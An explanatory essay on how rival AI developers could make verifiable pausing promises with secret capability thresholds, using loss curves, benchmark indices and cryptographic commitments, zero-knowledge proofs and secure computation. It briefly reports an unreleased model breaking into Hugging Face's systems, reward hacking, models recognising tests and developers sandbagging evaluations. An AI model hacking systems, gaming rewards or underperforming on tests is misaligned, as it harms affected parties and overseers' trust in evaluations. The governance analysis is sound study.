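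Microsoft avoided both problems by testing its MAI-2 base model on OpenAI's dataset with the same tokenizer. Its AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, reported a loss of 0.819, which put the model close to the base model of GPT-5.6 Sol. But that dataset comes from OpenAI's internal code, and Suleyman called Microsoft's access to it a special case. A and B would be unlikely to show each other their private code to compare secret thresholds, so they would need a test text from a third party.

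### Anthropic's reply

Kaplan (2026) responded on 4 December by publishing Anthropic's loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He welcomed OpenAI's disclosure and offered to work on shared measures, but argued that loss has serious drawbacks as the basis for a limit. Faisal explains that readers can compare only the shapes of the two companies' curves, because each company used its own data and units.

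Kaplan's main objection is that reinforcement learning after pretraining can make a model much more capable while barely changing its loss. To show this, he scored OpenAI's models on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. This is a real counterpart of the index that A and B use. The first three columns below give his figures, as reported by IT之家, and the last two apply a hypothetical limit of each kind.

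| Model | Loss | Index score | Limit: loss of 0.89 | Limit: index score of 140 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 | Continues | Continues |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 | Continues | Stops |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 | Continues | Stops |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 | Stops | Continues |

The loss limit stops GPT-4.5 first but lets through o3, which scores 12 points higher. Moving the limit to 0.902 would catch o3, but the new limit would be only 0.002 away from the loss of GPT-4o, the weakest of the four. Anthropic's models show the same pattern. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost identical losses but scored 130, 133 and 140.

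If A secretly promised not to go below a loss of 0.70, it could train a smaller base model that levels off at 0.71 and put the savings into reinforcement learning. A would keep its promise, but B would face a stronger rival. Kaplan worries that a cap would push the whole industry this way, and that flawed rewards in reinforcement learning can teach models to chase scores or pursue the wrong goals. He notes that automated misalignment scores in Anthropic's reports improve with model size, from 3.19 for the small Haiku 5.5 to 2.67 for Fable 5.2. But he concedes that larger models are also better at recognising tests, so this is weak support.

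The two chief scientists disagree less than the headlines suggested. Pachocki had already listed the same weakness, and he never proposed perplexity as the only measurement. They seem to disagree more about the purpose of a limit. Stopping GPT-4.5 before o3 is a mistake if the limit is meant to restrict what a model can do today, but reasonable if it is meant to restrict what a developer could soon make from a base model, because the same reinforcement learning might have taken GPT-4.5 further than o3. For a promise meant to reassure a rival, restricting current capabilities probably matters more, since B has to compete with finished models.

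Kaplan would combine an index of finished models' abilities, direct tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and a measure of how much AI is speeding up AI research. He would also place outside auditors inside companies and have companies wait before using a new frontier model to build its successor.

### Benchmark indices

The trigger that A and B chose, a capability index, is therefore close to Anthropic's preference. The Epoch Capabilities Index uses item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates the ability of models and the difficulty of tests on one scale. In its usual form, a model of ability *C* facing a test of difficulty *D* gets an expected score of

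1 / (1 + *e*^(−*a*(*C* − *D*)))

where *a* is how sharply the test separates strong models from weak ones. If *a* is 0.1, a model whose ability equals the test's difficulty gets 50%, and one that is ten points better gets 73%. But going from 30 points above the difficulty to 40 raises the score only from 95% to 98%, so an easy test cannot tell two strong models apart.

Every test eventually becomes easy for AI models. Understanding AI reports that on MMLU, a well-known test, GPT-3 scored 43.9% in 2020 and GPT-4.1 scored 90.2% in 2025. Honest scores can't go much above 93%, because about 6.5% of the questions contain errors. An index can remain useful after a test becomes easy by adding new tests, but this changes the index somewhat.

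This happened to Anthropic's version when the company released Claude Opus 4.8 and calculated the score from 11 tests, compared with 25 for earlier models. *Predicting Opus 4.8's Time Horizon from its AECI*, by abstatisticalconsulting, notes that all the plotted values had shifted slightly. Even a slight shift could decide whether a model at 179 has to stop. Anthropic's scores are also not directly comparable with Epoch's public ones, according to hugobowne in *Epoch AI*, because most of the company's tests are internal. If A used a private index and B used the public one, a score of 180 would mean something different for each.

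Even a fixed index has a margin of error. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* gives Gemini 3 Pro a score of 154, with an interval from 151.5 to 158.4, and GPT-5.2 a score of 152, with an interval from 149 to 157. Uncertainty of this size could easily start an argument about whether A has reached 180, although the thresholds of 180 and 200 are too far apart to be confused with each other.

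### Dangerous-capability tests and OpenAI's "critical" level

Most published thresholds refer to particular dangers, such as a model's ability to help someone make a biological weapon. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes one way to test for this in *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025). Novices attempt a simulation of the main steps, some with the model and some without it, and testers measure how much the model improves their success rate. This measures the danger more directly than any index does, but it is slow and expensive, and two companies that use different tasks or different novices cannot easily compare results.

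Test results depend heavily on how hard the testers try to bring out a model's abilities, which researchers call elicitation. In a talk summarised in Web Directions' *Why Traditional Benchmarks Fail Modern AI Models*, the OpenAI researcher Noam Brown criticised safety policies for often not specifying how much computing a model may use during a test. He gave the example of GPT-5.5, which could disprove a famous conjecture in geometry if it had enough computing and the right supporting software. A tester who allowed it only a little computing would have found no sign of this ability.

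OpenAI faced a dispute about such a threshold in the summer of 2026. In July one of its unreleased models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In early August OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that another model, Astra, had reached the "critical" level for cybersecurity in its Preparedness Framework, the company's safety policy. As quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI has paused work on its Astra AI model*, a model is critical if it can build working exploits for unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened real-world systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets given only a general goal.

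According to ITPro's headline, Astra passed the threshold, but Constantin (2026) wrote in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that it had come near. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI described the assessment as preliminary and said it had not classified Astra as critical. OpenAI nevertheless paused any work with Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements.

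OpenAI stressed that Astra had no part in the break-in. ITPro described Astra as the first OpenAI model to get a critical rating, so the company had evidently not given one to the model that attacked Hugging Face. A critic could argue that a model which breaks into another company has met the second half of the definition. OpenAI could reply that the target was not "hardened" or that the methods were not "novel", and the definition is too loose to decide who is right. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reports that OpenAI then announced it was rewriting the framework because its models were approaching or crossing thresholds that mostly dated from 2023.

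If the critical level had been secret, OpenAI could still have paused its work on Astra, but nobody outside the company could have compared the July break-in with the definition, and the rewrite would probably have gone unnoticed. However, by discussing the threshold in public, OpenAI told its rivals roughly how good Astra was at hacking. If the threshold had been private, OpenAI might also have been more willing to conclude that Astra had crossed it.

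### Research speed and Anthropic's "dramatic acceleration" level

Many people at the frontier worry most about AI that speeds up AI research, which is also the hardest candidate trigger to observe from outside. Anthropic acknowledges that public benchmarks cannot show this and that the evidence has to come from inside companies. It has since published its own measure. According to Infobae's *Anthropic plantea tres mediciones para saber qué tan rápido avanza la IA* (2026), Claude has led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development work since August and has had some part in more than 90% of it. A trigger set at "half of research work" could therefore be unmet or already passed, depending on whether it counts only the work Claude leads or all the work it contributes to.

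The same kind of ambiguity underlies a dispute over Anthropic's policy. In November, after METR reviewed Anthropic, METR's Ajeya Cotra wrote that the "dramatic acceleration" threshold appeared to have been crossed already, according to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. She presumably meant the level described earlier, which is two years of progress at the 2018–2024 pace made in one year.

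METR estimated that the index scores of Anthropic's models were rising 1.9 times as fast as before October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR's baseline was the pace in 2024 and 2025, which was probably already faster than the average since 2018. If it was at least 6% faster, METR's estimate would put the current pace at more than twice that average.

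There is also a case for the opposite conclusion, because the threshold concerns AI's contribution and METR attributed most, but not all, of the acceleration to AI. If AI was responsible for 60% of the extra speed, it raised the pace only to about 1.5 times the earlier rate. If the threshold referred to productivity, a reading Anthropic has since ruled out, the model was far past it, because staff who used the company's best internal model estimated that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI.

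Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, replied that many of METR's conclusions matched his own but that it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up research. In a statement that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces, he promised a report within weeks on where Anthropic stood against its policy. He defended the company's heavy redactions, saying the causes of the speed-up were commercially sensitive and could help others go faster. But METR, which had also seen the private version of Anthropic's August risk report, concluded that the public version "overall understates" the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

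If the threshold had been secret, METR could still have published its figure of 1.9, but readers would not have known that a figure near two mattered. If Anthropic had shown Cotra the threshold in confidence, she might have believed that the company had crossed it, but she could not have said so. The threshold's wording would have been just as ambiguous, and fewer people could have objected.

### Training to the test and quiet redefinition

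The best argument for secrecy is that people cannot game a test they have not seen. Kaplan cites Goodhart's law, which says that a measure becomes less reliable once people have a reason to influence it. Companies normally want their models to score well, but under a pausing threshold, A can keep training only if its model scores below 180. Training on the questions would raise the score and bring the pause forward, so a dishonest developer would instead test half-heartedly, or teach the model to fail those particular questions while keeping the underlying skill.

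So it helps if the reviewer keeps the questions secret from A. It might also help if A's training staff did not know the number, because then they could not aim for 179. Once A has paused, the incentive reverses, because A must pass safety tests to restart and gains by training on them. Secret questions help here too. But none of this requires A to hide the wording of its promise from everyone outside.

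A promise is easy to redefine when its wording is hidden, and companies have redefined even public ones. In September 2023 Anthropic promised to define its fourth safety level, ASL-4, by the time its models reached ASL-3. In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported that the current policy lacked the detailed "warning sign evaluations" for ASL-4 that the original had promised. Anthropic replied that the 2023 policy was outdated, that a 2024 revision had changed how the levels worked, and that it did define capability thresholds for ASL-4. Anthropic's main version history did not explicitly mention that it had dropped the promise, but a marked-up document linked from the same page discussed the change.

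Anthropic and OpenAI may have had good reasons for their changes, since thresholds written in 2023 were bound to fit the models of 2026 badly. A secret threshold would need revising just as often, and A would revise it alone. The risk that A redefines the threshold therefore seems to outweigh the benefit of hiding its wording, unless someone outside A holds a dated copy of the full text and must approve any change. A can then hide the number from B, and the questions can stay with the reviewer.

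### Wording the trigger

The margin of error needs the most thought. Epoch's intervals for Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 extend between four and five points above the models' scores. If A's index is about as precise, and A promises to pause when the upper end of the interval reaches 180, a model that scores 176 will trigger the pause. If A waits for the score itself to reach 180, a model whose true level is exactly 180 will fail to trigger the pause about half the time. The first rule is safer, and A can offset its strictness by setting a higher threshold before it signs.

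Faster progress requires more frequent testing. If A's scores rise by two points a month and tests are three months apart, a model could be six points over the limit by the time it is tested. The checklist below assumes that scores rise at this rate.

| What to settle | What A might write |
|---|---|
| Test version | The index as it stands on the signing date, with a fixed list of tests and weights. It applies to every model A trains, including those it never releases. |
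| Elicitation effort | The model gets the best tools and prompts that A's own staff use, and at least a stated amount of computing per question. |
| Who runs it | The outside reviewer, with questions A has not seen. If A's own score is higher, that score counts. |
| How often | Every four weeks during training, and again before staff start using the model. |
| Margin of error | A pauses when the upper end of the 90% interval reaches 180. |
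| When the test becomes obsolete | Once models answer 90% of the questions correctly, the reviewer picks a replacement, runs both tests on the same older models and sets the equivalent level. A starts no larger training run until that level is in force. |

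## Sealing the terms with cryptography

A can fix the text of its promise on a given date without giving anyone a copy. It uses a cryptographic commitment, a procedure that turns the text into a short value, and publishes the value. Nobody can work out the text from the value, but once A reveals the text, anyone can check that it is the original. The value is like a sealed envelope left in public view, so this section calls it a "seal", since "commitment" already means the promise. If A seals a level of 180 and its model later scores 181, A can't claim that the level was always 190.

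### Making a seal and opening it

The simplest seal uses a hash function, a public algorithm that turns a file of any length into a string of fixed length, called a hash. SHA-256, a US government standard, produces 256 bits. The same file always gives the same hash, and changing one character changes the hash completely. Nobody knows a practical way to work back from a SHA-256 hash to the file, or to find two files with the same hash. A would proceed like this:

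1. Write out the terms in full, with A's name and the date.
2. Generate a random value of 256 bits and add it to the file.
3. Hash the file.
4. Publish the hash somewhere that records dates and that A cannot edit, such as a newspaper or a public log.
5. Store the file safely. If A loses the random value, it can never open the seal.
6. To open the seal, publish the file. Anyone can hash it and compare the result with the hash from step 4.

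The seal is useless without step 2. The index has only 201 possible levels, from 100 to 300. If B can guess the rest of the wording, which is likely if both companies use a standard form, B can write 201 versions of the file, hash them all and find the one that matches. A laptop can do this in well under a second. If A adds a four-digit PIN, B has about two million files to try, which is still quick. Even 128 random bits, half the recommended length, would give B about 7 × 10⁴⁰ files to try, which would take about two billion years at a trillion trillion files per second.

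Cryptographers judge a seal by two properties. It is hiding if it reveals nothing about the message, and binding if nobody can open it to a different message (Balan, Learney and Wood, 2025, *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines*).

The exact definitions of hiding and binding both allow a cheat any realistic amount of computing. Suppose B picks any two messages and A seals one of them, chosen by a coin toss. The seal is hiding if B has at most a ½ + ε probability of guessing which message is inside, where ε is negligibly small. The seal is binding if A has only a negligible chance of finding two different messages, each with its own random value, that produce the same seal.

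No seal of this kind can be both hiding and binding unconditionally, meaning even against unlimited computing power. A seal that hides the message perfectly fits every possible message equally well, so other openings exist, and the seal is binding only because A can't find them. A hash-based seal is hiding and binding only as long as the hash function remains unbroken.

### Proving that the level is at most 190

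B gains little from a seal that might contain 300. A can rule this out with a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement about hidden data is true without revealing anything else about it. Such proofs are easier with a different seal, the Pedersen commitment, because people can do arithmetic on the sealed number.

Everyone first agrees on a very large prime *q* and two numbers, *g* and *h*, whose powers repeat after *p* steps when only the remainder after division by *q* counts. (*p* is also prime.) To seal a level *t*, A picks a random *r* from 0 to *p* − 1 and publishes

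*C* = *g*^*t* × *h*^*r*

as a remainder after division by *q*. To open the seal, A reveals *t* and *r*.

For example, let *q* be 23, *p* 11, *g* 2 and *h* 3, and suppose A seals 5 with a random value of 4. When divided by 23, 2⁵ leaves a remainder of 9, 3⁴ leaves 12, and 9 × 12 leaves 16, so A publishes 16. But 2⁷ × 3¹ also leaves 16, so A might equally have sealed 7 with a random value of 1. Every *t* from 0 to 10 has exactly one *r* that gives 16. B can therefore learn nothing about *t* from the 16, however powerful B's computers are, which makes the Pedersen commitment unconditionally hiding.

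The seal is only conditionally binding. To find the second opening, A has to know which power of *g* gives *h*, called the discrete logarithm. In this example it is 8, because 2⁸ leaves a remainder of 3, and anyone can find it by trial. If *q* is long enough, nobody knows how to find the discrete logarithm in a reasonable time on an ordinary computer. But if A made *h* by raising *g* to a secret power, A could open its seal to any number it liked, so *g* and *h* should come from a public source of randomness.

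Suppose A has sealed 180 in *C*. Anyone, including B, can divide *g*^190 by *C* without knowing what *C* contains. Because exponents subtract, the result is a seal on 190 − 180, or 10. A then has to prove that the new seal contains a number between 0 and 127.

The proof needs an upper limit because exponents wrap around at *p*. If A had sealed 200, the difference would be −10, which is equivalent to the enormous number *p* − 10. A therefore proves that the difference is small, since it can't directly prove that it is not negative. Seven binary digits are enough because they reach 127, and the largest possible difference, from the lowest level of 100, is 90. Six digits reach only 63, so a company with a level of 110, and therefore a difference of 80, could not have completed the proof.

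The proof has three steps:

1. A writes 10 in binary as 0001010 and makes a separate Pedersen commitment to each digit.
2. For each of the seven seals, A proves that it contains either 0 or 1, without revealing which.
3. B raises each seal to the power of its digit's place value (64, 32, 16, 8, 4, 2 or 1) and multiplies the results. A has chosen the random values so that the product is exactly *g*^190 divided by *C*.

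Seven binary digits can only represent a number from 0 to 127, so A's level is at most 190.

The second step works because a seal on 0 is a power of *h*, while a seal on 1 becomes a power of *h* when divided by *g*. So A has to show that it knows the exponent for one of two numbers, the seal or the seal divided by *g*. To show this for a single number *Y* = *h*^*r*, A picks a random *k* and sends *h*^*k*. B replies with a random challenge *x*, A returns *z* = *k* + *xr*, and B checks that *h*^*z* equals *h*^*k* × *Y*^*x*. The random *k* hides *r*. Someone who doesn't know *r* can pass only by guessing *x* beforehand and choosing the first message to fit.

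With two numbers, B still sends one challenge, and A splits it into two parts that add up to it. A can fix one part in advance, which lets it fake the proof for the number whose exponent it does not know. B's challenge then determines the other part, so A has to answer that one honestly. Both proofs check out, and B cannot tell which is fake. A can also replace B's challenge with a hash of its own earlier messages, which turns the proof into a file that anyone can check.

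B now knows that A's level is one of 91 numbers instead of 201. This stops a company from passing by setting its level at 300. But a company that never intends to stop can seal 180 as easily as an honest one, and it would pass every time. So the proof by itself doesn't change B's belief that A is bound, which stays at 0.4, its starting value in the earlier example.

### Opening one clause of a long document

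A's promise also contains clauses on testing, the length of the pause and the conditions for restarting. A can use a Merkle tree to open one of these clauses, perhaps to settle a complaint about how often it tests, while keeping the rest sealed.

Suppose there are eight clauses. A adds a separate random value to each clause and hashes the result. It then joins the eight hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, leaving four, and repeats this to get two and finally one. A publishes only this last hash, the root. To open clause 3, A shows the clause and its random value, along with the hash of clause 4, the joint hash of clauses 1 and 2, and the joint hash of clauses 5 to 8. B uses these to recompute the root and checks that it matches the published one. A has to supply three extra hashes for eight clauses and ten for a thousand.

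Each clause needs its own random value because B sees the hash of clause 4 when A opens clause 3. If clause 4 had no random value, B could find the level it contains by trying all 201 possible levels.

A reader who sees only one clause can't tell whether another cancels it. For example, clause 3 might require a test every four weeks while clause 7 lets A's chief executive suspend testing at will. To rule this out, either someone has to read the whole document before A seals it, or A has to publish the wording and seal only the number.

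### Running a rule that nobody else has seen

*Mechanism Design Without Disclosure* (Canetti, Fiat and Gonczarowski, 2026) uses a story about Goethe to show the risk of relying on a trusted go-between, and then shows how to manage without one. Goethe wanted to find out what the right to publish one of his poems was worth to his publisher, so he left a secret minimum price with his lawyer and invited an offer. The lawyer leaked the price, which meant the publisher could offer exactly that amount.

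They study mechanisms, which are rules, such as those of an auction, for turning people's reports into an outcome. In their simplest example, a seller seals a price and a buyer then states the most she would pay. If the price is at or below that amount, the seller unseals it and they trade. Otherwise, the seller proves that the price is higher without revealing it.

A could run its promise in the same way, with its level as the price and the model's latest score as the offer. If the reviewer reports a score of 176, A proves that its level is above 176 and continues training. If the score reaches 180, A can't produce such a proof, so it must open the seal and pause. A would have to send B a proof after every test, and if one didn't arrive, B would know that A had either reached its level or broken the rules.

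The proof compares binary digits. A has to show that its level, 180, is at least 177. In binary, 180 is 010110100 and 177 is 010110001. The two numbers first differ at the seventh digit, where 180 has a 1 and 177 has a 0, so 180 is larger. For every 1 in 177, A proves that its own number has either a 1 in the same place or a 1 in some earlier place where 177 has a 0. A never reveals which. It again does this by proving that it knows an exponent for at least one number in a set, a method Canetti and colleagues take from work published in 1994.

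Their main theorem applies beyond prices to any rule that its owner can write as a program of limited length and running time. The owner first publishes a seal on the rule and a proof that the rule has certain properties. In an auction, these would be that nobody loses by taking part or gains by lying, but the method works for any property the owner can formally prove. The participants then make their reports, and the owner announces the outcome with a proof that the sealed rule produces it. The rule stays hidden, even afterwards, apart from what people can infer from its properties and the outcome. A could use this to prove that its rule always requires a pause at some score no higher than 190 and never allows a restart without the reviewer's signature.

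The guarantees depend on some well-studied mathematical problems being as hard as cryptographers believe. They also depend on a cheat not having vastly more computing power than anyone has today, and even then there is a tiny chance of failure. The participants need random numbers that none of them can influence. The simple pricing examples also depend on nobody having a quantum computer that can calculate discrete logarithms, though other hard problems could replace that one. Those examples need so little computation that, according to Canetti and colleagues, they could run on a smartwatch.

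For a safety promise, all this covers only the step from a score to a decision. A proof that the level is above 176 is worthless if A tested half-heartedly and the true score is 183. Proving facts about how A trained the model is a separate and much larger task. B also does not know whether A really stopped, whereas a buyer knows whether she received the goods. The theorem ensures that a false announcement comes to light, but somebody still has to punish it.

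Canetti and colleagues add that their method can check compliance with a rule's literal wording but not its intent, because a zero-knowledge proof needs a precise formal statement. A's promise to pause at 180 is precise enough, but a human reviewer would still have to judge whether the safety measures are adequate for A to restart.

### Sealed declarations in nuclear arms control

*A Cryptographic Escrow for Treaty Declarations and Step-by-Step Verification*, by the arms-control researchers Philippe, Glaser and Felten, describes a complete scheme for sealing a long declaration and opening it in steps. They designed it for talks between the United States and North Korea. American plans called for North Korea to provide a full list of its nuclear sites and materials at the start, but North Korea saw this as a list of targets that the United States would keep if the talks failed. Under the scheme,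 North Korea would seal the full list at the start and open it site by site as the talks advanced.

The seal is a Merkle tree based on a map. A grid over North Korea, with points one minute of latitude and longitude apart (roughly a mile), has 151,200 points, each with its own place in the tree. For each point, North Korea seals either a description of the site there (probably 100 to 200 points) or a statement that nothing is there. The root would fit on a slip of paper that diplomats could bring to the first meeting.

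Each site's entry has two layers. The outer layer gives the type of facility, its location and its status. The inner layer gives the numbers of warheads and missiles and the amounts of uranium and plutonium. The outer layer includes only a hash of the inner layer, so North Korea could keep the inner layer closed until shortly before an inspection. A timestamp proves that a seal existed by a certain date. The outer layer also includes a random number from the inspectors, which proves that North Korea made the seal after receiving the number.

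The empty entries help catch omissions. If the United States suspected undeclared activity somewhere, it would name the coordinates and North Korea would open the entry for that location. If the entry described a site, both sides would wait for a scheduled inspection. If it was empty, inspectors would make a special visit, and might find that North Korea had lied in the declaration it sealed months before. That risk gives North Korea a reason to declare everything at the start.

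The talks collapsed in Hanoi in February 2019 without any such declaration. *Cryptographic Escrow of Nuclear Warhead Inventories for Early Commitment and Non-intrusive Verification* (Glaser and Philippe, 2017) had already applied the idea to warhead stocks. *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (Perry and Zhukov, 2025) later proposed a "Warhead Passport" that uses zero-knowledge proofs to show that a country is complying with a treaty without revealing its warhead data.

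The scheme suits A's readings better than its level, because only the readings can be false. An inspector can check a grid point by visiting it, but no visit would show whether 180 is the "true" level. A might ignore the level, but that wouldn't make it false. A could seal each test result on the day it came in, making 13 seals a year at one test every four weeks. Philippe and colleagues suggest that a country making regular declarations sign each one and include a hash of the one before, so that it can't remove or replace an old entry without breaking the chain. The reviewer could later pick a few dates at random and compare the sealed scores with A's raw test records.

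### What a seal leaves undone

A dishonest company could seal 201 versions of its promise, one for each level, and publish the hashes under different names. If its model later scored 195, the company could open the version with a level of 200 and point to its publication date. Every seal would be genuine, and B could not have known that the 201 were related because seals hide their contents.

The remedy is a public register with one entry per company. Each company signs its entry, and only seals in the register count. To change its terms, A adds a dated replacement linked to the old entry. B can see that something has changed, though not what, and can ask the reviewer about it. The register also makes it much harder for A to raise its level overnight, because A would have to register the new seal before relying on it.

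The register needs a defence against copying as well. Suppose A posts its Pedersen commitment *C* first. B can multiply it by *g*^20 and post the result as its own. B has now sealed "A's level plus 20" without knowing A's level, and as soon as A opens its seal, B can open the copy. To prevent this, the register can require each company to prove, when it posts a seal, that it already knows the contents, in a proof tied to the company's name. (If A and B want to find out whose level is higher, they need a different method, secure multiparty computation.)

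The seal also stays shut until A opens it, and A would rather not open it if its model has passed the sealed level. The register should therefore set opening dates and treat a missed opening as a broken promise, with the same penalty. In the first payoff table, A got 10 by racing while B slowed and 8 if both slowed, so the penalty has to be more than 2 on that scale, which could be a very large sum for a frontier developer.

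Alternatively, A could hand the decision to others by splitting the file and its random value among five holders, in encoded shares that let any three reconstruct them but tell any two nothing. Like Goethe, A would then depend on others to keep the secret, but it would leak only if three of the five holders were as unreliable as his lawyer.

A could also seal meaningless terms or an unrelated document. If the wording is public and only the number is secret, a proof that the number is at most 190 is enough to prevent this. If the wording must also stay secret, the reviewer can read the document before A seals it and countersign the hash.

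The hardest problem is that A can open its seal on time, show a sensible level of 180, and still turn out to have trained well past it. B would then have proof that A broke its promise, but only after the fact. To prevent the breach, B needs an enforceable contract and a way to check A's computers while they are running.

### How long a seal has to last

The seal needs to be binding only until A opens it, but it needs to keep the level hidden for as long as the level is worth knowing. That may be much longer than the two years A's promise lasts, especially if A's next promise uses a similar number. B can keep a published hash and attack it in 2040 with the computers available then.

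Finding two files with the same *n*-bit hash by trying files at random takes about 2^(*n*/2) attempts, and finding one that matches a given hash takes about 2^*n*. For SHA-256, that means 2¹²⁸ and 2²⁵⁶ attempts. As Philippe and colleagues point out, older hash functions have typically failed because it became feasible to find two files with the same hash. In 2017, for example, researchers published two different PDF files with the same SHA-1 hash. A company that still sealed documents with SHA-1 could prepare two versions and later reveal whichever suited it, but it would have to prepare both before publishing the hash. An attack discovered afterwards would help only if it could also produce a file matching the existing hash.

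Nobody will ever be able to work out the level from a Pedersen commitment, but anyone who could calculate discrete logarithms could open it to any number. A large enough quantum computer could do this, which would let A lie about the level it had committed to. If a hash were broken instead, B might also be able to work out the level.

AI has made it harder to estimate how long a cryptographic seal will stay secure. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) described an attack on HAWK, a digital signature scheme then under review as a possible US standard. The company's Claude Mythos Preview model found the attack in about 60 hours, for roughly $100,000, with light guidance from a researcher who was not an expert in that kind of cryptography. Human experts had reviewed HAWK for two years without finding it.

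The expected work of recovering a key for HAWK-256, the smallest version, fell from 2⁶⁴ steps to 2³⁸. The Hacker News (2026) reports that this takes about three hours and 42 minutes on a 96-core server. The larger versions are still impractical to attack, although Aumasson (2026) notes in *LLMs won't break symmetric crypto* that the estimated security of HAWK-512 has dropped from 128 bits to at most 108, and perhaps to as little as 81.

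This is weak evidence about hash functions. HAWK depends on a problem about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions, and the model found a symmetry in HAWK's lattice that nobody had exploited. Designers of ordinary hash functions try to remove every such pattern. Anthropic also tried the model on two hash functions, SHA-1 and Poseidon, and improved the existing attacks less than tenfold. A tenfold improvement on an attack that takes 2¹²⁸ steps would still leave more than 2¹²⁴ steps.

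Aumasson, a cryptographer who helped design the hash function BLAKE3, is confident that language models won't break established hash functions. He describes BLAKE3 as a long series of additions, bit rotations and similar operations, with no higher structure for a model to reason about. Researchers have also spent thousands of hours looking for statistical flaws in such designs. He is not neutral about BLAKE3, and a forecast of what AI won't be able to do is a weak basis for protecting a secret for ten years. But his technical reasons are good, and they fit the results so far. A and B should still be more careful than most users, because they are among the companies most likely to have a strong unreleased model, and perhaps an unpublished attack.

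Aumasson makes an exception for hash functions with a clean algebraic structure, such as Poseidon, which was designed to reduce the computation that zero-knowledge proofs need. The Ethereum Foundation faced the same choice for its cryptocurrency network in November 2026. According to CryptoPotato's *Ethereum Researchers Recommend Keccak-256 as Core Post-Quantum Hash*, its researchers preferred the older Keccak-256 because it has a long security record and newer proof systems can handle ordinary hash functions fast enough. Hash functions scramble their input in repeated rounds, and the rounds that attacks can't reach serve as a safety margin. HeadTopics' *Ethereum Foundation Selects Keccak-256 Hash Function For Network Security* reports that the best collision attacks reach 5 of Keccak-256's 24 rounds, compared with 38 of 64 for SHA-256.

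A mistake in assembling a cryptographic scheme is probably a greater danger than a broken hash function. Naskrecki (August 2026) reported in *AI Grinding for Fun and Cryptanalysis* that AI agents had found failures in eight published cryptographic constructions. One was a commitment scheme whose commitments could be opened to any message, so it was not binding. In each case, the flaw was in what the designers had built on their mathematical assumption, not in the assumption itself.

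A home-made seal could easily have one kind of flaw that Naskrecki lists. Suppose A seals the length of its pause in weeks, followed directly by random digits, and the file begins 120734. A could open this as 12 weeks with a random value starting 0734, or as one week with a random value starting 20734. Giving each field a fixed length prevents this. Using standard, well-tested software is safer still than designing a new scheme.

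Companies that distrust a single hash function can use two. If A publishes a SHA-256 hash and a Keccak-256 hash of the same file, the seal stays binding as long as either function is secure, but it stays hiding only if both are. Philippe and colleagues recommend more elaborate combinations that preserve every needed property as long as one of the functions is secure, so each side can choose a function it trusts.

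They also suggest making new seals if doubts arise about the old ones. A would take the original file, add the old hash and a new random value, hash everything with a newer function and register the result. When A opened the seal, the file would have to match both hashes, so A could not use the change to substitute a different level, provided it made the new seal before anyone could forge the old one. But a new seal can't restore secrecy, because B already has the old hash. If the level has to stay secret for decades, A would do better to put it in a Pedersen commitment from the start and leave it out of any file whose hash A publishes.

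## Comparing secret thresholds without revealing them

A can use a seal and a proof to show B something about its own level, but some facts the companies need depend on both secrets. Before signing, each may want to know whether both levels are at or below a ceiling, say 210. After signing, each may want to check every four weeks whether either company has reached its level. A trusted go-between could collect the numbers and announce the answer. Secure multiparty computation lets the companies calculate it together without a go-between and without showing each other their numbers.

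### The millionaires' problem

*Protocols for Secure Computations* (Yao, 1982) introduced the classic example, in which two millionaires want to know who is richer without learning anything else about each other's wealth. In the general version, several people each hold a private number and want to calculate a function of all the numbers without revealing more than they have to.

A physical version shows how this is possible. A lines up 201 locked boxes, numbered 100 to 300, one for each level B might have. A puts a slip reading "B is lower" in boxes 100 to 179 and a slip reading "B is not lower" in boxes 180 to 300. B goes in alone with a key that works only once, opens box 200, reads "B is not lower" and burns all the boxes. B then tells A the answer, but A never finds out which box B opened.

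Cryptographers call the digital equivalent oblivious transfer. Preparing an answer for every possible number is practical for 201 levels but not for very large ranges, so modern protocols compare binary digits instead. In principle, such methods work for any function a computer can calculate. In 2017 the Boston Women's Workforce Council used them to calculate pay gaps from the records of 166,705 employees at 114 companies that would not hand over their raw data.

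### One question, worked through

The ceiling question needs only two boxes, labeled "yes" and "no". A puts its own answer in the "yes" box and always puts "no" in the "no" box. If B's level is at or below 210, B opens the "yes" box and reads A's answer, which is also the joint answer. If B's level is higher, B opens the "no" box, reads "no", and learns nothing about A.

The example below uses the same small numbers as the earlier Pedersen commitment, so every result is a remainder after division by 23. The number 4 stands for "yes" and 2 for "no".

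1. B picks a secret number, 5, and calculates 2⁵, which leaves 9. This is the lock B can open. B's level is 200, so it puts this lock on the "yes" box. The two locks must multiply to 3, so the lock on the "no" box is 8. B sends A both locks.
2. A checks that 8 × 9 leaves 3. It then picks its own secret number, 4, and raises both locks to that power. 8⁴ leaves 2 and 9⁴ leaves 6.
3. A uses these results to disguise the contents. The "no" box contains 2, which becomes 2 × 2 = 4. A's level is 180, so the "yes" box contains 4, which becomes 4 × 6 = 24, leaving 1. A sends B the 4 and the 1, along with 2⁴, which is 16.
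4. B raises 16 to its secret power of 5, which leaves 6. It now knows that A multiplied the contents of the "yes" box by 6 and got 1. The only possibility is 4, so the answer is yes. B tells A.

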